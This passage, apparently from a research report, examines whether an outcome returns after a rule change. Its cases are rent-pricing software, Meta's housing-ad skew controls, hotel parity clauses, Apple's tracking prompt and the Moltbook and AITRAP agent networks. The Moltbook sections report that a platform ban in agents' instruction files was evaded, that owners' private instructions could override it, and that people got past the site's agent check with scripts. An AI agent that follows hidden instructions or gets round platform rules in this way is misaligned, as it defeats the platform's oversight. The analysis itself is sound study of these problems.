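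The recovery will be hard to measure because a tax cut of about 17 cents a litre expires just before the ceiling starts. However, German states may set different ceilings for particular regions, and researchers could then compare stations on either side of a boundary.

### Limits on rent-setting software

Many large American landlords use software that recommends a rent for each flat. The best-known supplier, RealPage, drew on private data from competing landlords, much like the service in the charger market that pooled its subscribers' sales data. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, arguing that landlords who shared data in this way could align their rents without talking to each other. Several authorities have since restricted the practice:

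| Rule | Date | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in San Francisco, Philadelphia and other cities | From 2024 | Rent recommendations based on rivals' private data | Public listings and a landlord's own data |
| New York state law | December 2025 | Software that coordinates rents between landlords | A landlord's own software and data |
| California state law | January 2026 | Shared pricing algorithms used as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressure on others to follow their prices | Use without an agreement or pressure |
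| RealPage's proposed federal settlement | November 2025 | Rivals' private data in live recommendations, and recent private data in training | Public data, and private data at least a year old for training |

No published study seems to compare rents before and after any of these rules took effect. The available estimates are of how much the software added to rents while landlords were free to use it. In 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated about $70 a month for an average flat priced by such software, while the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated about $25. Removing the private data would not necessarily lower rents by either amount.

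The earlier pricing pattern could re-emerge under the settlement. Rents change slowly, so a program trained on year-old data might recommend nearly the same rents as before, and landlords already publish their current asking rents online. An analyst could test this by comparing advertised rents in buildings that used RealPage with those in similar buildings that never did. Advertised rents are more useful here than the average rent tenants pay, which changes only as leases come up for renewal. But the two groups of buildings compete for the same tenants, so any fall in rents in the first group would probably spread to the second, and the comparison would miss part of it.

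## What happened when rules for online platforms changed?

The American limits on rent-setting software restrict the data a program may use, but not the rents themselves. Facebook accepted a similar rule in 2019, when it removed gender, age and other personal details from a tool that picks audiences for ads. The tool kept picking nearly the same kinds of people. A later settlement limited how skewed the audiences could be, and the skew in housing ads fell. European bans on hotel-pricing clauses and Apple's limits on tracking are two more cases where a rule blocked one way of getting a result but left others available.

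### A tool that ignored gender

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as customers or staff, and found other users who resembled them. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from housing ads. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook built a separate version of the tool, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. This version ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and zip code.

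In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the audiences changed. They made lists of 10,000 people from American voter records, gave each list to both the old and new tools, and showed the audiences the same ad for Google's search page. With an all-female list, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. With an all-male list, men made up over 99% with the old tool and over 95% with the new one. The two tools' results for age were also very similar.

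Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated it. They took large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina and used Facebook's reach estimates to work out what share of each list was in an audience.

| Source list | Tool | Share of the Black voters included | Share of the white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
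| Black voters | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | New | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these figures, the new tool's audiences are at least as skewed as the old tool's. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the new tool's audiences were slightly less skewed. Most people in the audiences were on neither voter list, so the evidence on race is only suggestive.

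The tool could work without the missing fields because other behaviour is correlated with them. Suppose three habits, such as following a particular shop, are each four times as common among women as among men, and are otherwise unrelated. People with all three habits are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as common among women as among men. If the site has equal numbers of men and women, an audience chosen for having all three will be about 98% female.

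This is immediate substitution, and nobody had to adapt. Facebook ran much the same procedure with fewer inputs, and advertisers who wanted to reach more people like their existing customers lost very little. An observer who took the persistent skew as a sign of a goal would be wrong at step 3 of the argument, because the outcome had hardly moved and nothing had pushed it back.

The rule also did not address a second source of skew, Facebook's delivery program. Once an advertiser has chosen an audience, the program selects who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted several job ads at one audience with a roughly equal mix of men and women. Women made up 72% of the people shown the ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66% of those shown the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence.

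### A limit on the skew itself

In June 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over its housing ads, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System* to bring the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the audience that could have seen it.

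The settlement measures the skew, or *variance*, of each ad as

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

$d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the ad's *impressions*, the times Meta showed it. Meta calculates $e_g$ as group $g$'s share of all the ads that everyone the advertiser targeted saw in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have a 50% share on that measure, but men get 40% of the housing ad's impressions and women get 60%, then $V$ is 10%.

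The U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023 in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. By the end of that year, $V$ had to be at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and by estimated race for 81.0% of them. These figures apply to ads with at least 1,000 impressions, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Ads with at least 300 have slightly lower targets.

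While a housing ad is running, the VRS measures the ad's audience so far, then raises or lowers its bid in the auction to reach the next user. This is a control loop of the kind Critch looks for, except that engineers built it to counteract the skew. The VRS doesn't receive the user's sex or race. It uses a summary of the user's activity on the platform, which works because activity correlates with sex and race, the same correlations that defeated the 2019 rule.

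*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Meta tested two versions of the system for two weeks. The better version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The improvement came in the first few days and then levelled off.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance. The table gives the share of housing ads with a variance of at most 10% by estimated race, among ads with at least 300 impressions. The figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and its earlier reports of June 2023, October 2023 and March 2024.

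| Date of report | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| October 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| March 2024 | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| October 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% |

The skew showed no sign of returning up to August 2024, when the last of these reporting periods ended. But Guidehouse calculates the figures from totals that Meta supplies. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but is much weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate.

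Imana and colleagues tested the VRS without Meta's help. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on. The ads were for things like golf, a hair product and university courses rather than housing, because advertisers may not run a housing ad without the label. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 unlabelled ads and below 10% in all 18 labelled ones. For gender, 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already below 5%, so there was little to correct.

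Outsiders can't see Meta's figures for $e_g$, so the researchers substituted the average delivery of the labelled ads. This weakens the race result, because labelled ads will naturally look close to their own average. The raw percentages are more convincing. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the label and 43–44% with it.

With the reduction, labelled ads on average reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12.0% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. The settlement permits this because it limits the difference between groups but does not regulate how many people an ad reaches.

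The measured skew also differs in other ways from the skew that matters to people. The formula counts impressions, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman counts as perfectly equal. The targets count every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political ads and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, a platform could leave its largest ads uncorrected and still meet an 81% target. The researchers present this as a possibility and have no evidence that Meta did it.

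Meta also voluntarily extended the VRS to American job and credit ads in October 2023, although no legally binding targets apply to them (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, much closer to the result with no label than to the result with a housing label. They tested only one product on three audiences, but the company and the basic system were the same in each case, so the binding targets probably caused much of the difference.

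Court oversight was set to last until 27 June 2026. The delivery program still favours people it predicts will respond, so if Meta switched the VRS off, the skew would probably return for the same reason as before, without anyone intending it. Outsiders could check for this by buying the same pairs of ads again.

### Hotels that charge less on their own websites

Booking sites such as Booking.com earn a commission on each room they sell. For years, their contracts included *price parity clauses*, which stopped hotels from charging less elsewhere. Some clauses covered every other sales channel, and others only the hotel's own website. Under these clauses, a rival site that accepts a lower commission can't attract customers with lower room prices, so commissions can stay high. France, Germany, Austria and Italy banned the clauses between 2015 and 2017.

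The rule change stopped booking sites from using contracts to keep a room's price the same wherever a guest booked it. But a site can also discourage discounts elsewhere through its choice of which hotels appear at the top of its search results. Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2020), in *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, modelled how a site could use its rankings to reduce price differences between channels. In their data, a hotel appeared higher in a site's results when its prices on other channels were higher. This is consistent with sites punishing hotels that charge less elsewhere, and it also means guests get worse search results.

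However, a ranking program could produce the same pattern without being designed to punish hotels. Suppose two hotels each charge €100 on a booking site that takes 15%, and one of them charges €90 on its own website. Of 1,000 people who see each hotel on the booking site, perhaps 40 book the first and only 30 book the second, because some guests find the cheaper price. The site earns €600 from the first hotel and €450 from the second. A program that ranks hotels by what they earn for the site will put the discounter lower, even if it has no data on prices elsewhere. If the discounter notices its lower position and raises its website price to €100, the prices will be equal again even though no clause requires it.

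The ranking evidence can't show whether that last step happens. It compares hotels with different prices, which may also differ in other ways that affect their position. It also doesn't establish whether the penalty started after the bans or had always existed alongside the clauses. For the earlier pricing pattern to return, prices on hotels' own websites would have to fall relative to those on the booking site after a ban and then rise again.

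The available price evidence suggests that the rule change initially had an effect. In a separate 2018 evaluation, the same three economists and Frank Schlütter used data from a price-comparison site on nearly 30,000 hotels in several countries. Where Booking.com had dropped its clause, hotels' own websites more often had the strictly lowest price. The ranking penalty, if it is one, had therefore not restored full price parity.

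Since November 2024, the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms, has banned Booking.com from using either kind of clause in the EU. The European Commission has said that the company may not achieve the same effect in other ways, such as charging discounters a higher commission or removing them from the site. In principle, this covers a deliberate ranking penalty too, but a regulator would have to distinguish it from a program that favours hotels with more bookings.

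The EU-wide ban may also allow a better comparison, because hotels in countries that had already banned the clauses could serve as the comparison group for hotels in countries that had not. This comparison is vulnerable to spillover, since Booking.com could change its ranking program for both groups at once.

### Apple's permission prompt

Until 2021, most iPhone apps could read the *Identifier for Advertisers*, a random code that was the same in every app on a phone. Advertising companies used it to recognise the same person in a game, a shop and a news app. Since April 2021, apps have had to ask users for permission to read the code, and early data suggest that between 60% and 95% refuse.

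Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, from before and after the rule. They examined the apps' code and recorded what each app sent over the internet in its first 30 seconds. For the later versions, they set the phone to refuse tracking. The results cover the 1,685 apps that ran properly.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
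|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tracking libraries per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Tracking domains contacted at first start | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the system version | 79.9% | 86.9% |

The rule closed the old route completely in these tests, but the table doesn't measure the outcome that matters, which is whether companies can still recognise a person across apps. A phone's model, system version, language and internet address may together be unusual enough to identify it, a method called *fingerprinting*. Apps were already sending most of these details before the rule, and the details also have ordinary uses such as fixing crashes.

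Kollnig and colleagues found definite evidence of a new way to track users across apps in nine apps, or about 0.5% of the sample. All nine used software from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The software collected details of the phone, sent them to Umeng's servers and got back an identifier that was the same in each app. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still doing it, and others had switched to a new address and added encryption that hid the contents. In a test of about ten apps on a newer version of iOS, the researchers did not see this behaviour, but they couldn't tell whether Apple had fixed the problem.

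The count of nine apps is a minimum, because a company can also match records on its own servers, where no outsider can see them. Nobody can calculate a return share from these data.

The study also has no comparison group, so some of the changes in the table may have nothing to do with Apple's rule. For example, one Google address went from 4.1% of apps to 47.4%, which the researchers attribute to a reorganisation of Google's own services. Android versions of the same apps would be a poor comparison group, even though Apple's rule didn't cover them, because marketing companies reportedly moved money from iPhone ads to Android ads after the rule.

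Apple seems to have gained most. Its definition of tracking covers linking an app's data with data from other companies' apps and websites, so it mostly excludes Apple's use of its own data. Kollnig and colleagues cite early reports that Apple's share of this advertising market had tripled. They also expect the rule to favour large companies that know a lot about their own users, such as Google and Facebook, over small data brokers. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had applied the rule.

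Apple has remained concerned enough about fingerprinting to add further rules. Since May 2024, developers have had to give an approved reason for using certain phone functions that can help identify a device. These declarations show what an app reads from the phone, but not what a company does with the data afterwards.

### Forbidding a route or limiting an outcome

| Rule | Outcome | New route | Comparison used | Who gained |
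|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook 2019: no demographic inputs | Skewed audiences | Correlated behaviour, at once | Old and new tools side by side | Advertisers who wanted similar people |
| Meta 2023: limit on skew in housing ads | Skewed delivery | None found | The same ad with and without the system | Unclear, since fewer people saw each ad |
| Bans on hotel parity clauses | Equal prices on every channel | Possibly lower search rankings | Hotels with different prices elsewhere | Hotels, and booking sites if rankings deter discounts |
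| Apple 2021: consent for the identifier | Recognising people across apps | Fingerprinting in a few apps, and perhaps matching on servers | The same apps before and after | Apple and other large platforms |

At Facebook, a rule that forbade one route to the outcome left most of the outcome in place, while a rule that limited the outcome itself reduced it. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because Sapiezynski and colleagues mainly measured who was in an audience, while measurements under the later settlement covered who saw an ad. But both results concern the same company and the same kind of harm, so they are the best evidence here that the type of rule matters. The hotel and Apple cases show possible new routes to the old outcome, but not how much of it came back.

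One reason to expect this difference is that a rule banning one way of producing an outcome works only if the remaining ways are much worse. Whoever writes the rule has to guess in advance what those are. A limit on the outcome itself applies however the outcome is produced, but it loses this advantage if the outcome is measured too narrowly. For example, the European caps on dark trading limited a total that left out periodic auctions.

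A rule that specifies the outcome can also fail. Apple's policies forbid developers to use data from a device to identify it uniquely, by whatever method. Umeng's identifier seems to have broken that rule, but Apple couldn't inspect what happened on Umeng's servers. Meta's housing targets were numerical and backed by a court, and Meta controlled every auction. No single company controls hotel prices, and a regulator could hardly require hotels to charge different prices on different sites, since many would choose equal prices anyway.

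An outcome limit is also a less useful experiment for anyone looking for a collective goal. If skew stays low because a controller corrects it every few hours, an observer can't tell from the figures whether anything was pushing it back up. They would have to look for that pressure elsewhere, perhaps in how much the controller has to correct. A ban on one route to the outcome gives weaker protection but is a more informative test, because the outcome can still return.

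## What do language-model agents do when their platform's rules change?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, could change what thousands of agents did by editing a text file, whereas people usually had to decide how their programs would respond to new rules for auctions or petrol prices. After one edit, cryptocurrency posts in the main forum fell sharply but returned within two weeks. The return looks more like weak enforcement than adaptation, but the data are too messy to be sure.

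### Instructions that agents download

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of forums. Its members are agents, programs that use a language model such as Claude or GPT to choose their actions. They typically run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moltbook's instructions reach its agents. After an owner installs Moltbook as an add-on, the agent regularly downloads a checklist called heartbeat.md and works through it. It looks at recent posts and may comment on one or write its own. A second file, skill.md, explains what agents can do on the site and gives general advice. A third, rules.md, sets limits.

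Owners also write private files that set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs. So an agent may change its behaviour because the platform edited a shared file, because its owner edited a private one, or because it read other agents' posts. Agents are influencing each other only in the last case.

### Six edits and what followed

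Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. They found the edits by comparing 41 copies of the three files saved by the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They then compared the week before each edit with the week after, except for the last edit, where they used only the four days after.

| Date | Edit | Before and after |
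|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1%, then 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9, then 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055, then 4,167 |
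| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day: 12,176, then 31,629 |
| About 1 March | A new, shorter checklist | Posts per day: 33,868, then 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints worked at once, while agents ignored soft guidance until it became a step in the checklist, but their distinction between the two is unclear. The March checklist included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", which reads like soft guidance, yet the researchers count it as a hard constraint, apparently because posting fell by 48%. If they classify instructions by whether they worked, their conclusion is true by definition. The same checklist made upvoting an explicit step, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly.

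In February, the platform limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. New agents had averaged about 3.8 posts and 29 comments on their first day, and afterwards they averaged 3.6 posts and 0.4 comments. The posting average is still above the limit, so some agents apparently exceeded it. The comment limit could have reduced the average to 0.4 only if a tiny minority of agents had been writing almost all the comments. More likely, a different kind of agent had begun to join.

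Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that 62.8% of the 2.19 million Moltbook posts he collected up to 29 March were token transactions rather than conversation. Most of these were *minting* posts, short lines of code that claim a quantity of a digital token. A website outside Moltbook reads the posts and credits the tokens, which an owner can then move to a digital wallet. On 9 February, the day after the new limits, 73,750 agents posted for the first time, and 96% of that day's posts were token transactions.

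An agent that joins only to claim tokens has no reason to comment. The same flood helps explain the result for 5 February, because only 8.2% of token posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of the rest. In both cases, a change in who was posting could be mistaken for a response to the edited file.

### Crypto posts fall and come back

On 14 February, skill.md gained the line "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general". (m/general is the main forum, and an NFT is a tradable digital certificate of ownership.) Crypto posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because the number of other posts fell too.

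The paper's tables don't include the other posts, but their number can be estimated from the data it reports. If 24,055 posts were 40.5% of the total, there were about 35,300 others a day before the ban and about 7,500 a day afterwards.

| Period | Crypto posts per day in the main forum | Other posts per day there | Crypto share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before 14 February | 24,055 | About 35,300 | 40.5% |
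| Week after | 4,167 | About 7,500 | 35.7% |
| Week before 25 February | At most 1,800 | Unknown | 15.1% |
| Week after | At most 16,800 | Unknown | 53.1% |

Posts that the ban did not cover therefore fell by 79%. If crypto posts would have fallen by the same proportion without the ban, the ban reduced them by about a further 18%, not by 83%. This comparison is doubtful, however, because token posts and conversation came from largely separate groups of agents. Fewer than 4% of the agents in Ayan's data produced both.

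The baseline is also poor. Posting peaked on 9 February in Ayan's data, at 371,221 posts, and on 11–12 February in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, at 148,897 a day. The two datasets clearly differ in coverage, but in both the peak came just before the ban, so posting would probably have fallen the following week whatever the file contained.

The share then kept falling, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. That week overlaps with the week after the ban by about three days, so the two figures aren't independent. After the edit of 25 February, the share jumped to 53.1%, higher than before the ban, but the number of crypto posts had probably not recovered as far. Even if all of Moltbook's 31,629 posts a day that week had been in the main forum, about 16,800 a day would have been about crypto, which is still 30% below the old level. (The table's other upper limit comes from the same calculation.)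 Whether an analyst would report an overshoot or a partial return therefore depends on whether they measured it by share or by number.

Neither would have found re-emergence. Crypto posts returned to the main forum, where they were still banned because none of the other five edits lifted the ban. Same-route recovery is therefore the better description. The likely reason is weak enforcement, since the ban was only a sentence in a file, and an owner who wanted tokens could override it with private instructions.

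Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that compliance with the filter faded partly because agents moved to neighbouring kinds of content. That would be re-emergence, but their figures track only the banned kind. A better test would follow token posts across the whole site. The ban left open two forums devoted to minting, mbc20 and mbc-20, which together received about 412,000 posts by the end of March. If minting moved there after 14 February and then grew, weekly counts would show it. Ayan reports only totals for these forums, but both research teams have released their data, so somebody could count the posts by week.

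The cause of the rebound is also unknown. The puzzle should have reduced spam, but the looser rules on following arrived at the same time and may have given spam more reach. A rise in the price of a token that week could also have caused the rebound. Every agent downloaded the same file, so there was no group under the old rules to compare with. A post becomes publicly visible only after the agent solves the puzzle, and two thirds of posts that week were still pending, so many of the crypto posts in the rebound may never have appeared on the site.

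### The shutdown

Moltbook also had an interruption that editing a file could not bypass. Around the end of January, security researchers found its database open to anyone, and the site went offline. When it returned on 3 February, the platform had cancelled every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the shutdown to check a method for telling scheduled agents from those that people prompt directly. The method takes the gaps between an agent's posts and divides their standard deviation $s$ by their mean $\bar g$:

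$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar g}$$

An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0, and one that posts in bursts separated by long silences can score above 1. Li treats scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people who prompted their agents directly came back first, and that this supports the method.

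But the same paper reports that 47.9% of agents active from 3 to 6 February had regular timing, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before people re-engaged. Both counts could be right, because they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other. If every login key had stopped working, no agent could have resumed until somebody reconnected it. Agents also look more regular in a few days of data than in two weeks, as Li found when extending the study period.

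Irregular timing isn't a reliable sign of a human either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their study. But about a quarter of the gaps between those agents' actions were shorter than a second, which suggests that scripts were involved.

Even the length of the shutdown is unclear. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. The paper's counts also include some comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

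The shutdown does show that the network could not restart by itself. Thousands of owners, or perhaps far fewer, had to reconnect their agents. After the restart, posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, and posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Li takes these falls as evidence that people had been promoting both topics. But references to "my human", a phrase from Moltbook's own instructions, fell even more steeply than posts about consciousness. A fall after the restart is therefore not enough to distinguish topics that people promoted from topics that the platform suggested.

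### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li also found four accounts that wrote 32.1% of the comments collected up to 5 February but only 0.5% of those from the following days. When more than one commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so one script probably ran all four. In the summary, Li attributes the drop to action by the platform, but whoever ran the accounts may have stopped on their own.

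The limit of 100 comments a day was already in skill.md on 5 February, when the four accounts wrote about 118,000 comments, an average of nearly 30,000 each. The platform evidently did not enforce the limit in software, which may be why Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no effect from it.

It is hard to say how far this kind of commenting fell. Li tried to collect every comment up to 5 February, but after that concentrated on posts with at least 20 comments. The four accounts had mostly targeted new posts with few upvotes, so the later sample could easily miss a similar operation. The first figure may also be too high. Ayan counts 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone, which would mean the four accounts wrote less than 3% of that day's comments.

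Other accounts were also commenting in bulk. One wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours on the same day, and 39% of all the comments Li collected had no author's name. The share of comments written by these four accounts collapsed, but nobody has shown that automated bulk commenting, a broader outcome, fell at all.

### How many people were behind the agents?

The two main studies disagree about whether individual accounts controlled many Moltbook agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the platform's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agent profiles, and all but eight of those accounts controlled exactly one agent. They conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms.

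The sources disagree partly because they count different agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the registered agents had posted or commented. Many of the others may be accounts that a script created and nobody used. Wiz's count also predates the 73,750 newcomers of 9 February, while the data on X accounts run into March.

The number of linked X accounts may not match the number of people running agents. Of the linked accounts, 98.8% had the default picture, and the median account had no followers. They could belong to private people who rarely use X, or to a few people who opened a new account for every agent. Linking an agent to a human is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so some operators may not be counted at all.

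Other evidence makes the claim of "no bot farms" hard to accept. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents and found at least one sign of shared control in 13.7% of them, such as identical posts or numbered versions of the same name. Some of these signs are weak, including an agent replying to its own posts. *When Agents Talk* reports two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. It also found that people could get past the site's check for AI agents and post through an agent's account with an ordinary script.

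*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the figure of 17,000 as evidence of fabricated identities, but describes it as the number of humans researchers could establish. This is weaker than claiming that 17,000 people controlled everything.

Whether a goal can be attributed to the network depends partly on how many people control the agents. Suppose 880 agents go back to posting tokens after a ban. If each person runs 88 agents, this could be the work of ten people, and any common purpose would be theirs. The data would then contain little more than ten independent observations. If each person runs only one agent, 880 owners may have responded separately to the same reward.

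### When everyone has the same instructions

Agents can also behave alike without contact with each other. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 63.4% of posts were in the main forum. Every posting example in the saved files named that forum, so the pattern may not reflect a shared preference.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked more directly for influence between agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared posts from different days. After the first burst of activity, the average meaning hardly changed from day to day, although individual posts still varied widely. Yet the agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with.

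Meanwhile, 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone inactive more than two days before Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. A stable average in a changing population looks like one of Critch's processes, which continue no matter who carries out the steps. But similar language models following the same checklist could produce that stability without any control loop between agents.

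*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) reached a compatible result from ten weeks of data. The study tested nine methods of predicting which forums an agent would join next. Methods based on a forum's popularity, or on which forums tended to share members, were more accurate than those based on estimates of each agent's tastes. Adding the agents' descriptions of themselves did not improve the predictions. The platform's structure seems to have influenced which forums agents joined more than the agents' personalities did.

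This evidence doesn't rule out influence between agents. But the agents share a file, and when the platform edits it, thousands of them may change their behavior within half an hour. An observer who doesn't know about the file could easily mistake their response to the edit for coordination.

### A smaller platform with 22 agents

AITRAP, which opened in October 2026, is a public arena where 22 agents add steps to shared chains of reasoning and earn credits for them. Lei and Lei (2026) followed it for nine days in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*. On 19 October, the four highest-scoring agents held 97.2% of the total activity score. By 25 October, the top four held 49.4%, or 56.7% if seats that may belong to the same entity count as one.

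Two sets of changes came in between. On 19 October, the platform replaced a steep tax on daily earnings with a milder one. Two days later, it raised the credits for less common kinds of contribution. The same update rewrote the code that some agents used to choose their actions, which until then had always favoured extending an existing chain. This rewrite alone could have spread out the activity, even if no agent responded to the new credits.

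Before the changes, the top four agents held 97.2% of the score. Their share had already fallen to about half by 22 October and stayed there for the three remaining days, which is too short a period to tell whether the old concentration would return. The share held by agents ranked fifth to tenth rose from at most 2.8% to about 43%, while the bottom twelve still had very little. The top ten together held 92–93% after the changes. No earlier figure for the top ten is available, but it must have been at least the top four's 97.2%.

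Lei and Lei disclose other facts that call for caution. The first author built the platform and made both changes. The paper states that this author operates none of the 22 seats, but it also describes test entries the author made through one of them. Lei and Lei don't claim that either change caused the fall.

Their most useful finding is that the platform's announcement did not match its code. The platform had announced a tenfold reward for certain contributions, but the code typically gave 2.85 times the basic amount, and only under four conditions. The bonus had also started at least 40 hours before the announcement. An analyst who relied on the announcement would have had the wrong rule and the wrong starting date.

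Nobody seems to have published a study in which some agents on a live platform received a new rule while similar agents kept the old one. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) comes closest. The study ran its own agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and gave them all the same seven-step checklist while varying the short prompt that started each session. A rule-change test would instead vary the shared instructions and keep the starting prompts fixed.

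## What evidence would separate a collective goal from separate incentives?

Separate incentives could explain nearly every case in which an outcome returned after the real rule changes in trading, pricing and online platforms. Such a return is weak evidence of a collective goal because it would often happen with or without one. To tell the two kinds of network apart, an observer has to find something that would be common in one and rare in the other.

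### How much a return should change our minds

Suppose price matching is banned in 1,000 markets like the charger market. In 50 of them (5%), the programs have a collective goal of keeping the margin high, and in the other 950 each program only tries to earn money for its owner. The margin returns by a new route with probability 0.9 if the programs have a collective goal. The probability is still 0.7 if they have separate incentives, because competition, learning and closures can also restore a margin.

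The margin then returns in 45 of the 50 markets with a collective goal and in 665 of the other 950. Somebody who sees a return in one market should therefore put the chance of a collective goal at

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.7} = \frac{45}{710} \approx 6\%$$

The return raised the probability of a collective goal by about one percentage point. If the observer also sees something ten times as likely under a collective goal as under separate incentives, the odds rise from 45:665 to 450:665, and the probability rises from about 6% to about 40%.

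These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many markets have a collective goal. But they show that the ratio between the two probabilities matters more than how striking the return looks. A margin that stayed down would be more informative than one that returned, because it would lower the probability of a collective goal from 5% to 1.7%. Raising it to 50% through returns alone would take about twelve, each after a different ban. Even that assumes the returns are independent evidence, which they probably aren't, because separate incentives strong enough to restore the margin after one ban will probably do so after the next.

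The tenfold observation also has to be independent. An observer who counts both the return and the weeks of low prices that caused it has probably counted much of the same evidence twice.

### Agents that give up their own payoff

If the programs share a goal, some of them might take a lasting loss to restore the margin, which none should do if each works only for its owner and can predict the loss.

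An investment is hard to distinguish from a sacrifice until it pays off. Suppose a week of low prices costs a seller €600 in profit but discourages undercutting that would have cost it €100 a week. The seller breaks even after six weeks, but an observer who stops watching after four sees a loss of €200 and may conclude that the seller gave up money for the group. Game theorists call this a *repeated game* because the same players meet again and can reward or punish each other later, as Calvano's simulated pricing programs did.

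A seller that is about to close provides a better test. It won't benefit from next month's high prices, so separate incentives give it no reason to lose money on a week of low prices now, but a collective goal still might. However, the program may have no information that the shop is closing, or the owner may have a second shop on the same marketplace. A rival could also be paying the seller to keep its prices low.

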